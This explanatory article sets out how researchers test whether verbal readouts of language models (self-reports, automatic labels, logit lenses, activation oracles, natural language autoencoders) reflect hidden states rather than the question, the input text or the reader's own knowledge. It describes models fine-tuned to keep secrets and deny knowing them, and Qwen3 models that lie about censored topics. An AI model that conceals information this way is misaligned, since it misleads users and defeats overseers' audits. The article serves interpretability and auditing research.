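# How to test whether a verbal readout of a language model reports the model's internal state

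## What a verbal readout is, and where its answer can come from

A large language model computes with long lists of numbers that people can't read directly. Since about 2020, researchers have built several ways to turn those numbers into words. They ask the model to describe its own state, have a second model write a short description of one of its parts, or feed the numbers to a decoder that produces text. A verbal readout is the text that any of these methods produces. It is easy to believe because it is easy to read, but a fluent sentence about a model's internal state may not come from that state. To find out where the words come from, an investigator removes or changes one possible source at a time and checks whether the words change.

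### Hidden states, layers and positions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text "The capital of France is" has five tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Every layer alters the vector, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens. The vector at one layer for one token is called a hidden state, or activation, so a layer and a token position identify each hidden state. The largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 48 layers and 1,600 numbers per state. For the five tokens above, it computes 240 hidden states, or 384,000 numbers. It then uses the last token's hidden state in the top layer to calculate a probability for every token that could come next.

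A state's content depends on both its token position and its layer. Information in these models flows only from left to right, so if "capital" comes before "France", the state over "France" can contain information about "capital", but not the reverse. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) read the last token of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers, and the readouts moved from Great Britain to the Great Depression and then to Alexander the Great.

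The target model is the model whose states someone wants to read. The reader is whatever turns a state into words, and it may be a decoder, a labelling model or the target model itself.

### Self-reports, automatic labels and decoders

In a self-report, the target model is its own reader. It receives a question in ordinary text and answers with a statement about itself. In the prompt that *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) prints in full, the user poses as an interpretability researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's neural activity, promises to do so on half of the trials, and asks whether the model detects an injected thought and what it is about. On the injection trials, the experimenters add a vector that represents a word to the model's hidden states while it runs, a technique called concept injection. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*,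 Lindsey (2026) requires the model's description of its state to be accurate and grounded, meaning that a different state would have produced a different description. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" gives an accurate but ungrounded report, because it learned the phrase in training. The state must also influence the description internally, rather than through text that the model has already written. Lindsey adds a fourth condition, that the model register the state as its own before putting it into words, but has only indirect evidence for it.

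An automatic label describes a component of the model across many inputs, not a state at one moment. The component may be a single neuron or a feature, which is a pattern of activity that a separate algorithm extracts from the hidden states. A second language model is given text snippets on which the component is active, along with the activation values, and proposes a short explanation. The approach goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), in which GPT-4 wrote explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. The vast majority scored poorly, but somewhat more than 1,000 neurons got an explanation that covered most of their strongest activity. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) applied the method to features. These labels describe how a component's activity correlates with the input text, but not what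 the component does. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that is active on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences.

Decoders take the hidden state itself as input. The simplest is the logit lens, which reuses the target model's last step. To predict the next token, the model multiplies its top-layer state by a matrix, W, which gives one score per token in the vocabulary. The logit lens multiplies a state h from an earlier layer by the same matrix, and the scores Wh show which tokens would rank highest if the model stopped there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the example of a twelve-layer model processing the sequence A B C A B, where the lens might rank C among the top 20 tokens at layer 6 and first at the end. Middle layers may store information in a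 different format from the top layer, so a variant called the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer. The Jacobian lens instead weights a state by its average effect on the model's later computation. All three lenses produce ranked tokens rather than sentences.

Patching hands the state to a full language model. To read the state over "CEO" in some sentence, Ghandeharioun and colleagues proceed as follows:

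1. They run the target model on the sentence and save the state over "CEO" at a chosen layer.
2. They may transform the saved state, for instance to fit it to a different model that will do the reading.
3. They start the reading model on a second prompt, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", and run it up to a chosen layer.
4. There they overwrite the state over the question mark with the saved one and let the computation continue.

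Because the prompt sets up a repeating pattern, the model tends to write the word that the saved state stands for. A prompt such as "Tell me facts about X" produces a description instead. The logit lens is the special case in which the saved state goes unchanged into the top layer. *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) describes nearly the same procedure with a simpler prompt, in which the hidden state replaces a placeholder followed by "Please repeat the previous message".

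Patchscopes and SelfIE use a language model without further training. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) calls them training-free and contrasts them with readers trained for the task. Readers are trained because an ordinary model has not learned to process a hidden state inserted into its prompt from elsewhere, so its output may distort or lose the content.

Activation oracles are trained readers that answer questions. The prompt in Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, consists of a layer number, one placeholder token for each hidden state, and any question, for example "Is this a positive sentiment?". After the oracle's second layer, each inserted state v is scaled to the length of the state h already at the placeholder and added to it:

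h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The oracle is trained on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about the instructions the target model had received, answering yes-or-no questions adapted from seven classification datasets, and predicting up to 20 tokens that came before or after the passage the states were taken from. In one demonstration, the target model had learned to give hints about a secret word, "tree", without saying it. When the researchers inserted its states into the oracle's prompt, the oracle named the word, which did not appear in the target's input.

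*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes a hidden state without being asked a question about it. An NLA consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives a hidden state inside a fixed prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and outputs a vector. Training rewards the pair when that vector is close to the original hidden state. This objective does not require every sentence in the paragraphs to be true, and the paper reports that they contain false claims about the input text at a substantial rate.

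### Four possible sources of one readout

An early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. It replied in Russian to one English message that mentioned vodka. When Anthropic audited the model before release, NLA explanations of the hidden states over that message repeatedly referred to a user whose real first language was Russian. A statement such as "the user is Russian" could get into a readout in four ways.

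The answer could come from the question. An investigator who inserts a state into an activation oracle and asks "Is the user Russian?" has already supplied the word, and a "yes" may be mere agreement. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite habit in oracles based on the Qwen models, which frequently answer "No" regardless of the question. Self-report prompts tend to supply more than a single word. The prompt about injected thoughts, for example, tells the model both that a thought may have been injected and how likely that is. The question can't be the source in the Anthropic case, because the verbalizer's prompt is the same for every state and doesn't mention Russia.

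The answers could come from the input text. The message contained the word "vodka", and later hidden states may well keep a trace of it. A reader that recovers the word can work out the rest. Bauer and colleagues call this text inversion, where the reader reconstructs the text around a state and answers from the reconstruction. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes of oracles to text inversion, because most of their training consists of predicting tokens near a state. Such an answer may be correct, but the investigator already had the text. Viegas (2024) raised the same doubt about a classifier that read a user's wealth from a chatbot's hidden states. It predicted a wealthy user from the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", but it may have picked up only an attribute of the words, not of the user.

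For the Russian reply, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. The explanations also mentioned Russian at positions before "vodka", where no trace of the word can exist. This evidence rules out the most obvious cue, but not the rest of the message, where the model seems to have picked up on fainter ones.

A third possible source of the answer is the reader's own knowledge and training. The reader, being a language model, associates vodka with Russia whether or not the target model made that connection while processing the message. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reader that has to name the country of origin of a person called Alice. The target's state may contain the country, or the reader may extract only the name and add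 what it happens to know about Alice. The paper uses the term "privileged information" only for what someone can learn by inspecting the internal states but not by prompting the model and reading its answers.

Chen and colleagues found a smaller version of this problem in their own readouts. When a state yields "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the state may hold only "Mount Everest", and the reader may have added the rest by continuing its own sentence. They therefore score each word by its probability with the state in place minus its probability without it. A reader can also invent details. An NLA that read a text about Korean historical records reported a reference to a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the text did not contain. A fluent claim that the state does not support is a confabulation, and a reader that tends to mention Russia could produce one here.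 Some evidence points the other way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted language names in the explanations for five conversations, each of which ended in a different language. The explanations named the language that the model would later use, and references to other foreign languages stayed near zero.

The remaining source is the hidden state, where the target model represented the user as a Russian speaker. The reader put that representation into words. The best evidence for this came from outside the readout. The explanations led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, and they later found such data. Even so, "Russian" was hardly privileged information, because anyone could see that the reply was in Russian. The readout also showed that the representation appeared long before the reply, and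 it gave the researchers a lead on its cause.

A single sentence can draw on several of these sources, and checking whether it is true does not show which ones. If the reader guessed from "vodka" that the user is Russian, and the user is Russian, the readout is right about the user but may still be wrong about the model's internal state.

### The same problem in work on probes

The difficulty is older than verbal readouts. In the late 2010s, researchers studied language models mostly with probes, small classifiers trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a hidden state. Probes predicted many properties accurately. But a probe learns from labelled examples, so high accuracy could mean either that the hidden states encode the property or that the probe had learned to work it out itself.

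Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure the second possibility. For part-of-speech tagging it works like this:

1. Train a probe on the real task, which is to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, and note its accuracy on new sentences.
2. Draw a tag at random for every word in the vocabulary and keep it fixed. If "dog" draws the tag for verbs, every "dog" in the corpus counts as a verb, whatever the context.
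3. Train the same kind of probe on the same hidden states to predict the random tags. No language model can have learned them, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag.
4. Subtract. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

They tried this on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the numbers in a state, scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A larger probe, a neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Because the larger probe did almost as well on the random tags, its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo. With only 10 hidden units, it still scored 97.2% on the real tags, and its selectivity rose to 16.6. Selectivity can also change a conclusion about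 the model. Linear probes were slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but they were more selective there (31.4 against 26.0).

Three years later, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a result inconsistent with this reading of control tasks. They wrote the tagging task as a prompt for GPT-2 and trained only a prefix, a string of artificial tokens placed before the prompt to steer the model towards the task. For comparison, they also trained two separate probes, one linear and one larger, and they repeated everything on a copy of GPT-2 with its parameters reset to random values. The table gives the accuracies in per cent.

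| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Real tags, reset GPT-2 | Random tags, reset GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Larger probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Prompting ranks worst of the three methods on selectivity because it learned the random tags best, but it looks best in the reset-model test because, with nothing useful in the states, it barely beat the 12.58% that comes from always guessing the most common tag. Its score on random tags, or control accuracy, fell from 74.48% with the trained model to 7.66% with the reset model (last column). That score should hardly have changed if it measured only the method's own capacity to memorise. Control accuracy therefore depends partly on the representation, since a trained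 model makes each word's identity easy to recover, which helps with memorising arbitrary tags as much as real ones.

The objection limits what selectivity can prove, but random labels are still useful. Hewitt and Liang themselves suggested that ELMo's first layer gives probes easier access to word identity. The reset model doesn't settle the matter in favour of prompting either. Li, Cotterell and Sachan acknowledge that noise in an untrained network may stop the prefix from learning, and a low score would then be weak evidence of how much prompting can learn by itself from good states. Random labels and random models are different controls, so a readout method can pass one and fail the other.

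A reader that is itself a language model makes all of this harder. A linear probe starts with no knowledge. What it adds to an answer it must pick up from its training labels, and scrambling the labels gives at least a rough measure of the amount. A language model arrives with the link between vodka and Russia already in its weights, and no scrambling of labels takes it out. It also responds to the wording of a question, and it can write an unlimited number of different answers where a probe chooses among 45 tags. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the computation after patching can add information that the saved state did not hold. Li and colleagues found that when the reader has knowledge the target model lacks, it makes up answers from its own. For Barez and colleagues, strong performance by such a reader is not enough to show that it analysed the hidden state. The controls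 for verbal readouts thus have to cover more than the probe literature needed:

| Possible source | How it could yield "the user is Russian" | Control that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| The question | The question already contains the word "Russian" | Reword the question, or ask about a property that is absent; for self-reports, add runs with no injection |
| The input text | The reader recovers "vodka" from the state | Give a reader the text and no state, and compare the scores |
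| The reader's knowledge and training | The reader links vodka with Russia, or mentions Russia out of habit | Replace the state with an average, with random numbers or with the state from another input |
| The hidden state | The target model represents a Russian speaker | Keep the words fixed and change the layer, position or context; read a model trained to have a known hidden property |

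## Measuring what can be answered without the hidden state

The simplest control is to give a model the text without the hidden state. Suppose an activation oracle answers "yes" when asked whether a user is Russian. The investigator gives a language model the user's message as ordinary text, asks it the same question, and repeats this over many messages. The model's accuracy is the text-only baseline. This model should be the reader itself or one of equal ability, because almost any reader could beat a weak model's baseline.

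Only the part of a reader's score above this baseline can count as privileged information. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that someone who reads the hidden state can outperform someone who reads the transcript only on statements that the state supports and the input does not. Its example is a secret that fine-tuning has put into a model.

Suppose two readers answer the same N questions, one from the hidden states and one from the text. If b is the number of questions that only the state reader gets right, and c the number that only the text reader gets right, their accuracies differ by (b − c)/N. Equal scores show only that b equals c, so the states may still contain information that the text lacks. For example, the readers would score equally on a quiz about capital cities whatever else the states contained, because the text is enough to answer it,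 so the quiz can't show whether the states contain anything more.

The state reader may score higher for reasons unrelated to the state, such as having had more attempts or training in the expected answer format.

### A benchmark that needs no hidden states

Li and colleagues applied this control to factual questions that earlier work had used to show that readers succeed. In a typical item, the target model processes the fragment "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin," and the reader then completes "The official currency of". The fragment does not contain the answer, so answering requires some knowledge of the world. But Llama 3.1 8B served as both target and reader, so the reader already has the same knowledge as the target.

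The experiment tested two readers, Patchscopes and latent interpretation tuning (LIT). Patchscopes took the state over the last token and inserted it into each of the reader's 32 layers in turn. An item counted as correct if any of the 32 outputs contained the answer. LIT is a method by Pan and colleagues that activation oracles developed from. It trains the reader on questions about the instructions a target model has received. In this experiment, LIT took the states over all tokens and gave one output. For both readers, the scores are averages over the target's layers 1 to 15. The baseline was an ordinary copy of Llama that received the fragment and the question as text. All outputs stopped after 20 tokens.

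| Question about | Items | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 128 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| A dish's country of origin | 36 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| An athlete's position | 1,344 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| An athlete's sport | 1,088 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| A product's maker | 864 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| A star's constellation | 176 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
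| Average | | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |

On average, even with access to the hidden states, LIT did no better than a model that only read the fragment, and Patchscopes did much worse. The pattern was similar for a second model, Ministral 8B, with scores of 0.68 for text only, 0.61 for LIT and 0.27 for Patchscopes.

The two questions about athletes are exceptions to the average results. On both, LIT beat the Llama baseline by a statistically significant seven or eight points. This advantage could come from privileged information, or from LIT's training to answer briefly, since an ordinary chat model loses points whenever it takes more than 20 tokens to reach the answer. Testing a baseline model with the same training in short answers would help distinguish these explanations. The exceptions don't change the main finding that a reader can do well on this benchmark without any hidden states.

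The Patchscopes scores are also unstable. When Li and colleagues ran the same test with the jobs one after another instead of in parallel, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.49, and the score on athletes' sports rose to 0.86, above the text-only baseline. The order of the jobs should not change what the states contain, so a single Patchscopes run that beats its baseline by ten points is weak evidence.

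Changing the reader had a larger effect. Ministral answered 68% of the questions from text, but when Li and colleagues trained it to read Llama's states, it scored between 0% and 20% on the six tasks. They acknowledge that their training may have been inadequate. Even so, the result shows that a reader can fail to extract much of the information in the states, even when they clearly hold the answer to an easy question, or at least the text needed to work it out.

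### From state to recovered text to answer

Equal scores leave open how LIT gets its answers. It might pick up "dollar" from a state in which the target model has already retrieved the currency. Or it might recover the words "New Zealand" and supply the currency itself, which would be text inversion. Li and colleagues tested whether the second route could work by building it from separate parts:

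1. They ran the target model on a fragment and saved its states at layer 15.
2. They passed the states to an inverter, a language model that they had trained on 8.8 million passages to output the exact text behind a set of states.
3. They gave the recovered text and the question to a Llama model that never saw any state.
4. They scored its answers in the usual way.

The inverter recovered the fragments almost word for word when it was given the states of all tokens. It scored 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of text overlap. An ordinary Llama that answered from the recovered text came within one percentage point of the text-only baseline on each of the six tasks, so it also matched LIT on average.

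A single state gives a much rougher reconstruction. From the state over the last token of "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005.", the better of two inverters, with a BLEU score of only 13, produced "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005." Llama still answered 44% of the currency questions and 39% of the product questions from the reconstructed text, more than Patchscopes with its 32 attempts. It did worse than Patchscopes on athletes' sports (49% against 73%) and constellations (5% against 28%). When Li and colleagues limited Patchscopes to one source layer and one insertion layer, its scores fell to between 6% and 16%, and Llama scored higher using the reconstructed text on five of the six tasks.

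The experiment shows that the states hold enough of the text to account for LIT's scores, but not that LIT works by recovering the text. When the two models know the same facts, LIT would answer "dollar" whether it recovered the text and worked out the answer itself or read the answer from the state. Accuracy on this benchmark therefore cannot distinguish the two methods.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* has since turned this route into a method. Its reader reconstructs the source text, and a second model answers questions from the reconstruction. The evaluation scores the answers against the source text, which has at most 64 tokens, and separately checks how many proper nouns and numbers the reader recovered. This is a good test of whether a reader invents things, but it can't show that the reader reports privileged information, because a perfect score means only that the reader has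 recovered the input.

Others have tried to train readers not to answer from recovered text. Karvonen and colleagues gave their activation oracles mostly single states for the classification tasks, because an oracle that receives the states of a whole passage can solve many of these tasks by text inversion. Bauer and colleagues built training questions that an oracle could not answer by recovering nearby text. Their oracles were less vague and invented less, but were only marginally more capable.

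### Facts that appear nowhere in the text

A better test uses facts that the target model has learned and the text does not reveal. Li and colleagues built one with PersonaQA, a dataset of 72 invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They had other models write 500 biographies and interviews for each persona and fine-tuned the target model on them. They then ran the target on "My name is" followed by a persona's name, and asked the reader, which had never been given the biographies, about the six attributes.

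PersonaQA has three versions. In the original, the attributes fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket. PersonaQA-Shuffled keeps the names and reassigns the attributes, which makes Aziz a French skier who likes Argentine barbecue. In PersonaQA-Fantasy, everything is made up, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama, averaged over the six attributes.

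| Dataset | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaQA | 15 | 33 | 23 |
| PersonaQA-Shuffled | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| PersonaQA-Fantasy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row shows how a reader can beat a text-only baseline without any privileged information. On country of origin, LIT scored 72% and the baseline 36%. For Ministral, the scores were 100% and 3%, apparently because the baseline model tended to chat or refuse instead of answering. By the rule alone, this would count as a clear success. After the shuffle, LIT's score on the same question fell to 1%. It had been guessing the country from the name, and the baseline scored lower only because it didn't commit to a guess.

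Li and colleagues also took the Llama target that had learned the shuffled facts and scored LIT's answers against the original facts, which it had never been taught. LIT named the original country for 94% of the personas and the shuffled one for about 3%. They conclude that LIT relied on its own knowledge of the world. But like LIT, the target started as a Llama model, so it may still have linked the name with Pakistan after fine-tuning. In either case, LIT rarely reported what the target had been taught.

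Patchscopes did better on the shuffled facts, scoring 24% on sports and 27% on board games. Li and colleagues also prompted an ordinary Llama with the text 32 times, using different random seeds, and again counted an item as correct if any output contained the answer. This model scored 19% on both attributes without being given the hidden state. The extra attempts matter because there are few popular sports, and 32 guesses will often include the right one.

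No reader got any of the invented facts right in the Llama runs, although the target had learned them. When asked directly, the target answered correctly for 50% to 92% of the personas, depending on the attribute. The text-only baseline was zero, so this test, unlike the benchmark of factual questions, could have detected privileged information, but it found none.

Li and colleagues then trained the reader, instead of the target, on an enlarged set of invented personas and had it read the states of an ordinary Llama that had never encountered them. A reader that reported only what the target had learned should have scored zero. LIT scored between 12% and 45% on the six attributes, and Patchscopes between 24% and 50%. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so lucky guesses explain some of the correct answers, but none could have come from the target's knowledge. The reader needed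 only a persona's name to answer from what it had learned in training.

In a related run, the target knew the facts, and the reader had learned about 160 of the 200 personas and was asked about the other 40. LIT averaged 24%, compared with 27% when the target knew nothing. The comparison is loose because the personas differed, but it gives no sign that the target's knowledge helped. If Li and colleagues had reported only this run, the result would have looked like a modest success.

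### Oracles that recover what fine-tuning put in

Karvonen and colleagues got a more favourable result with broader training. The original PersonaQA was not public, so they built their own shuffled version with guidance from Li and colleagues. They fine-tuned several target models on it, then used oracles to read the states over "My name is" followed by a name. They had trained these oracles only on states from the models before fine-tuning.

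| | Li and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target models | Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B | Qwen3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| Trained reader | LIT, trained on questions about instructions | Oracle, trained on those questions, classification and prediction of nearby text |
| Personas | 72 | 100 |
| Reader's accuracy on shuffled facts | About 4% (Llama) | About 14% on the open models, 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5 |
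| Compared with | A model that sees only the text, about 1% | An untrained reader that sees the same states, about 5% on the open models |
| Invented facts | 0% | Not tested |

The oracles clearly improved with training, but it is less clear whether they read the fine-tuned facts, because an untrained reader is not a text-only baseline. Training also teaches an oracle to give short, plausible answers, and a plausible sport is sometimes the right one. The missing control is to ask the same oracle the same questions about states from the model before fine-tuning, which can't contain the shuffled facts. If the score stayed near 14%, the oracle would be guessing.

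Karvonen and colleagues argue that the scores may be low because their fine-tuned models' knowledge of the personas is brittle and hardly present in the states. The models correctly answered more than 80% of open questions about the personas, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about the same facts, which is close to chance. A model can have a fact in its weights without retrieving it when it processes "My name is". A linear probe on the target's states averaged only 25% on Li and colleagues' enlarged dataset, which supports this explanation. The zero on invented facts may have another cause, because a reader that has never encountered the word "Zephyrball" may be unable to spell it even if the state represents it. Karvonen and colleagues chose the shuffled version partly because it uses familiar vocabulary.

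Their stronger evidence comes from tests by Cywiński and colleagues on models trained to keep secrets. One target had learned to treat every user as the same gender and to deny knowing it. When a user asked "What gender do you have on file for me?", the reply didn't reveal the gender, but the oracle named it correctly in 97% of cases. A reader that saw only the exchange would have to guess between two answers, so the oracle scored well above any text-only baseline. On 20 targets that each hid a word, like "tree" in the earlier example, the oracle found the word in 21% of cases, against 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals.

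The third secret fits the rule less well. The target received an instruction in base64, a standard way of encoding text, and had learned to follow it without revealing it. The oracle recovered the instruction in 59% of cases, against 52% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. A method that got the model to reveal the secret through prompting alone, without using hidden states, did better than the oracle. The instruction was also in the prompt, so anyone who can decode base64 could read it there.

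Karvonen and colleagues also used subtraction to remove the text's contribution. They ran a fine-tuned model and its original on the same request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, subtracted one set of hidden states from the other, and gave the oracle the difference. Because both models had processed the same words, most of what remained came from the fine-tuning. The oracle could identify the subject of the training from such differences, such as risky financial advice. An automated investigator using these readouts did about as well as one using an existing method for comparing models, and slightly better than one that could only talk to the models.

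The two groups of results are therefore compatible. Oracles can extract some information that is absent from the text. A difference in training probably does not fully explain why Li and colleagues found none, because an oracle trained only on LIT's data still reached 91% on the gender test in its best run. The kind of knowledge probably also matters. A habit that fine-tuning builds into every reply may shape the states on any prompt, while one persona's favourite drink becomes relevant only when someone asks about it. Whether readers can recover facts of this narrower kind is still disputed, and settling that requires first showing that the states contain them.

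Accuracy tests cannot rule out that an oracle infers something the target has not. In a summary of the oracle work, Anthropic warns that an oracle could, for example, infer that a user is Irish from several details the target represents, even if the target has not inferred this itself.

### Why a model changes its mind, and what it will not discuss

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* applied the control to questions closer to those an investigator would ask. A model that reasons in writing sometimes stops, writes "Wait", and tries something else. The researchers collected about 2,300 examples of this from Qwen3 32B's work on arithmetic problems, choosing ones where the preceding text did not make the reason obvious. They gave the oracle the states from a few tokens around the point where the model changed course and asked why it was about to backtrack.

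About 10% of the oracle's answers were both correct and specific. The researchers discarded every case in which a language model could answer from the preceding text alone, which left about 5%. Filtering question by question isolates the cases where only the oracle was right, which a comparison of average scores would partly hide.

They also ran two text-only baselines on 181 cases. A model given only the tokens whose states the oracle had received got none of them right. A model given those tokens and the user's problem got 51 right, or 28%. The oracle beat both on these cases, but it was right only about 10% of the time overall, so the 181 cases were probably not a random sample, and the size of its lead is weak evidence about backtracking in general.

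The jump from 0 to 51 shows how much the choice of text matters. A state over "Wait" carries information from everything before it, so a baseline given only "Wait" has far less information than the oracle. A fair baseline has to include all the text that the target model had processed up to that point. The same reservation applies to some of the oracle's better results. It predicted the tokens before a given passage with a score of 45%, against 19.5% for a model given only the passage, but recovering earlier text is text inversion. On multiple-choice questions about backtracking, the oracle scored 66% and a model given only the probed tokens scored 47%, a difference of about three questions out of 15.

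This objection does not apply to one success. The researchers added a vector for "pirate" to the target's states, at a strength too low to change its output noticeably. A model that read the output found nothing unusual, but the oracle detected the change. However, the oracles were at or near chance on tasks where recovering the text could not help. For example, when the researchers asked an oracle to predict the answers to arithmetic problems before the target model had written them, it kept returning "10" and "12", even when the answer was −8369.

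The researchers also tried the oracle on topics that Qwen3 models lie about or refuse to discuss: the persecution of Falun Gong, the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 and the detention camps in Xinjiang. The oracle is itself a fine-tuned Qwen3 and learned the same facts in training. The researchers gave an ordinary Qwen3 the transcript and asked it the same questions about what the model was hiding. It did about as well as the oracle on most prompts and gave more detail on two of the three topics.

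They then ran the oracle without any states. It revealed censored information more readily than before, and on Falun Gong and Tiananmen it sometimes outperformed the oracle given real states, probably because training it to answer all kinds of questions had weakened its own censorship. Testing an ordinary copy of the model would not detect this effect, because that copy has not had the training. A trained reader therefore needs two baselines, one from an ordinary model given the text and one from the reader itself without the state.

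### Labels computed from a model's own states

Self-reports need the same control, although no decoder is involved. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) had tested whether a model can report on its own activity, in four steps:

1. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on short sentences about everyday conduct, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and saved its states.
2. They chose a direction in the space of states. This was either the direction that best separates acceptable from unacceptable conduct, or a principal component, one of the directions along which the states vary most.
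3. They measured how far each sentence's state lies along the direction and divided the sentences into two groups.
4. In a new prompt, they showed the model some sentences with their group labels and asked it to label another one.

The model did better than chance. Ji-An and colleagues took this as evidence that it can monitor its own states, since the labels came from those states.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether the labels, which had been computed from hidden states, could be predicted from the sentences alone. For the labels from the first principal component, they trained linear classifiers on input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before any layer has processed them. They averaged the embeddings over each sentence, which discards word order. Given as many labelled sentences as the model, the classifiers matched or exceeded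 its accuracy. The result was similar for Llama 3.1 70B.

Singh and colleagues suspect that, for the direction that separates good from bad conduct, the model works out that the labels are about ethics. They shuffled the ethical labels before computing the direction. The new direction still assigned every sentence to a group, but the groups no longer had an obvious meaning. The model's accuracy dropped almost to the level of always choosing the larger group. This fits their explanation, but it is weaker evidence than the results from the embedding classifiers, because a model might have access to the meaningful directions in its states and still fail to learn an arbitrary one from examples.

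They found the same problem in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), in which a prompt contradicts something the model has learned. One prompt contains the false statement that George Auriol worked in London, followed by a question about where he worked. The correct answer is Paris. The experimenters measured the strength of each "belief" by patching the model's states into another prompt and counting how often "Paris" or "London" appeared in the output. They sorted the results into three levels and had the model predict the level from labelled examples.

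Singh and colleagues gave linear classifiers only the embeddings of two names, such as "Paris" and "London", without the question or the false claim. On a test set balanced across the three levels, where guessing yields 33%, the classifiers scored between 48% and 54%, while Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B scored between 39% and 47%. The comparison favored the classifiers, which learned from at least 450 examples while the models learned from 30. Still, the results show that the labels can be predicted from the input better than chance. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers pick up something as simple as how common a name is.

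They conclude that a model can pass these tests without privileged access, but leave open whether a better test could require it. They describe one experiment that comes closer to requiring it. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to make choices for 100 imaginary people. Each person weighed five attributes of an item such as a flat or a refrigerator, using weights that the experimenters had drawn at random. When the experimenters asked the model in a separate conversation how much each attribute mattered, its answers correlated at 0.54 with the weights behind its choices. For the model without fine-tuning, which is the text-only baseline here, the correlation was 0.10. An outsider could still estimate the weights by watching the model choose, as the experimenters did, so the information is privileged only relative to someone who sees a single conversation.

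## Changing the wording of the question

Even if an oracle beats a text-only baseline, its answers may depend on how the investigator worded the question. For example, "Is Russian the user's first language?" and "Is the user a native speaker of Russian?" mean the same thing, but the oracle may answer them differently when given the same hidden state. A paraphrase test measures how much the readout depends on wording.

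### Crossing questions with hidden states

The test has five steps:

1. Write several questions with the same meaning. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires the variants to share the same task, inserted content, answer format and scoring, so that they differ only in phrasing.
2. Save hidden states from several inputs, including some that should produce different answers.
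3. Ask every question about every state. Each combination of a state and a wording is a cell.
4. Sample several answers in each cell, with the reader's random sampling switched on.
5. Compare the spread between states with the spread between wordings.

The comparison comes from generalizability theory, which psychologists developed to find out how far a test score depends on the particular items and raters. Code a "yes" as 1 and a "no" as 0, and write y for answer number r to wording w about state s:

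y(s, w, r) = μ + a(s) + b(w) + c(s, w) + e(s, w, r)

Here μ is the overall average, a(s) the effect of the state, b(w) the effect of the wording, c(s, w) their interaction and e the sampling noise. If these effects are independent, their variances add up:

total variance = σ²(state) + σ²(wording) + σ²(interaction) + σ²(noise)

The interaction between wording and state is large when a wording shifts the answer for some states but not for others. Measuring it requires repeated answers for each combination of state and wording, because with only one answer the interaction can't be separated from the noise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes this point about language models used as graders and uses three answers per combination.

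An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose an oracle answers "yes" at these rates:

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| First wording | 80% | 70% |
| Second wording | 40% | 30% |

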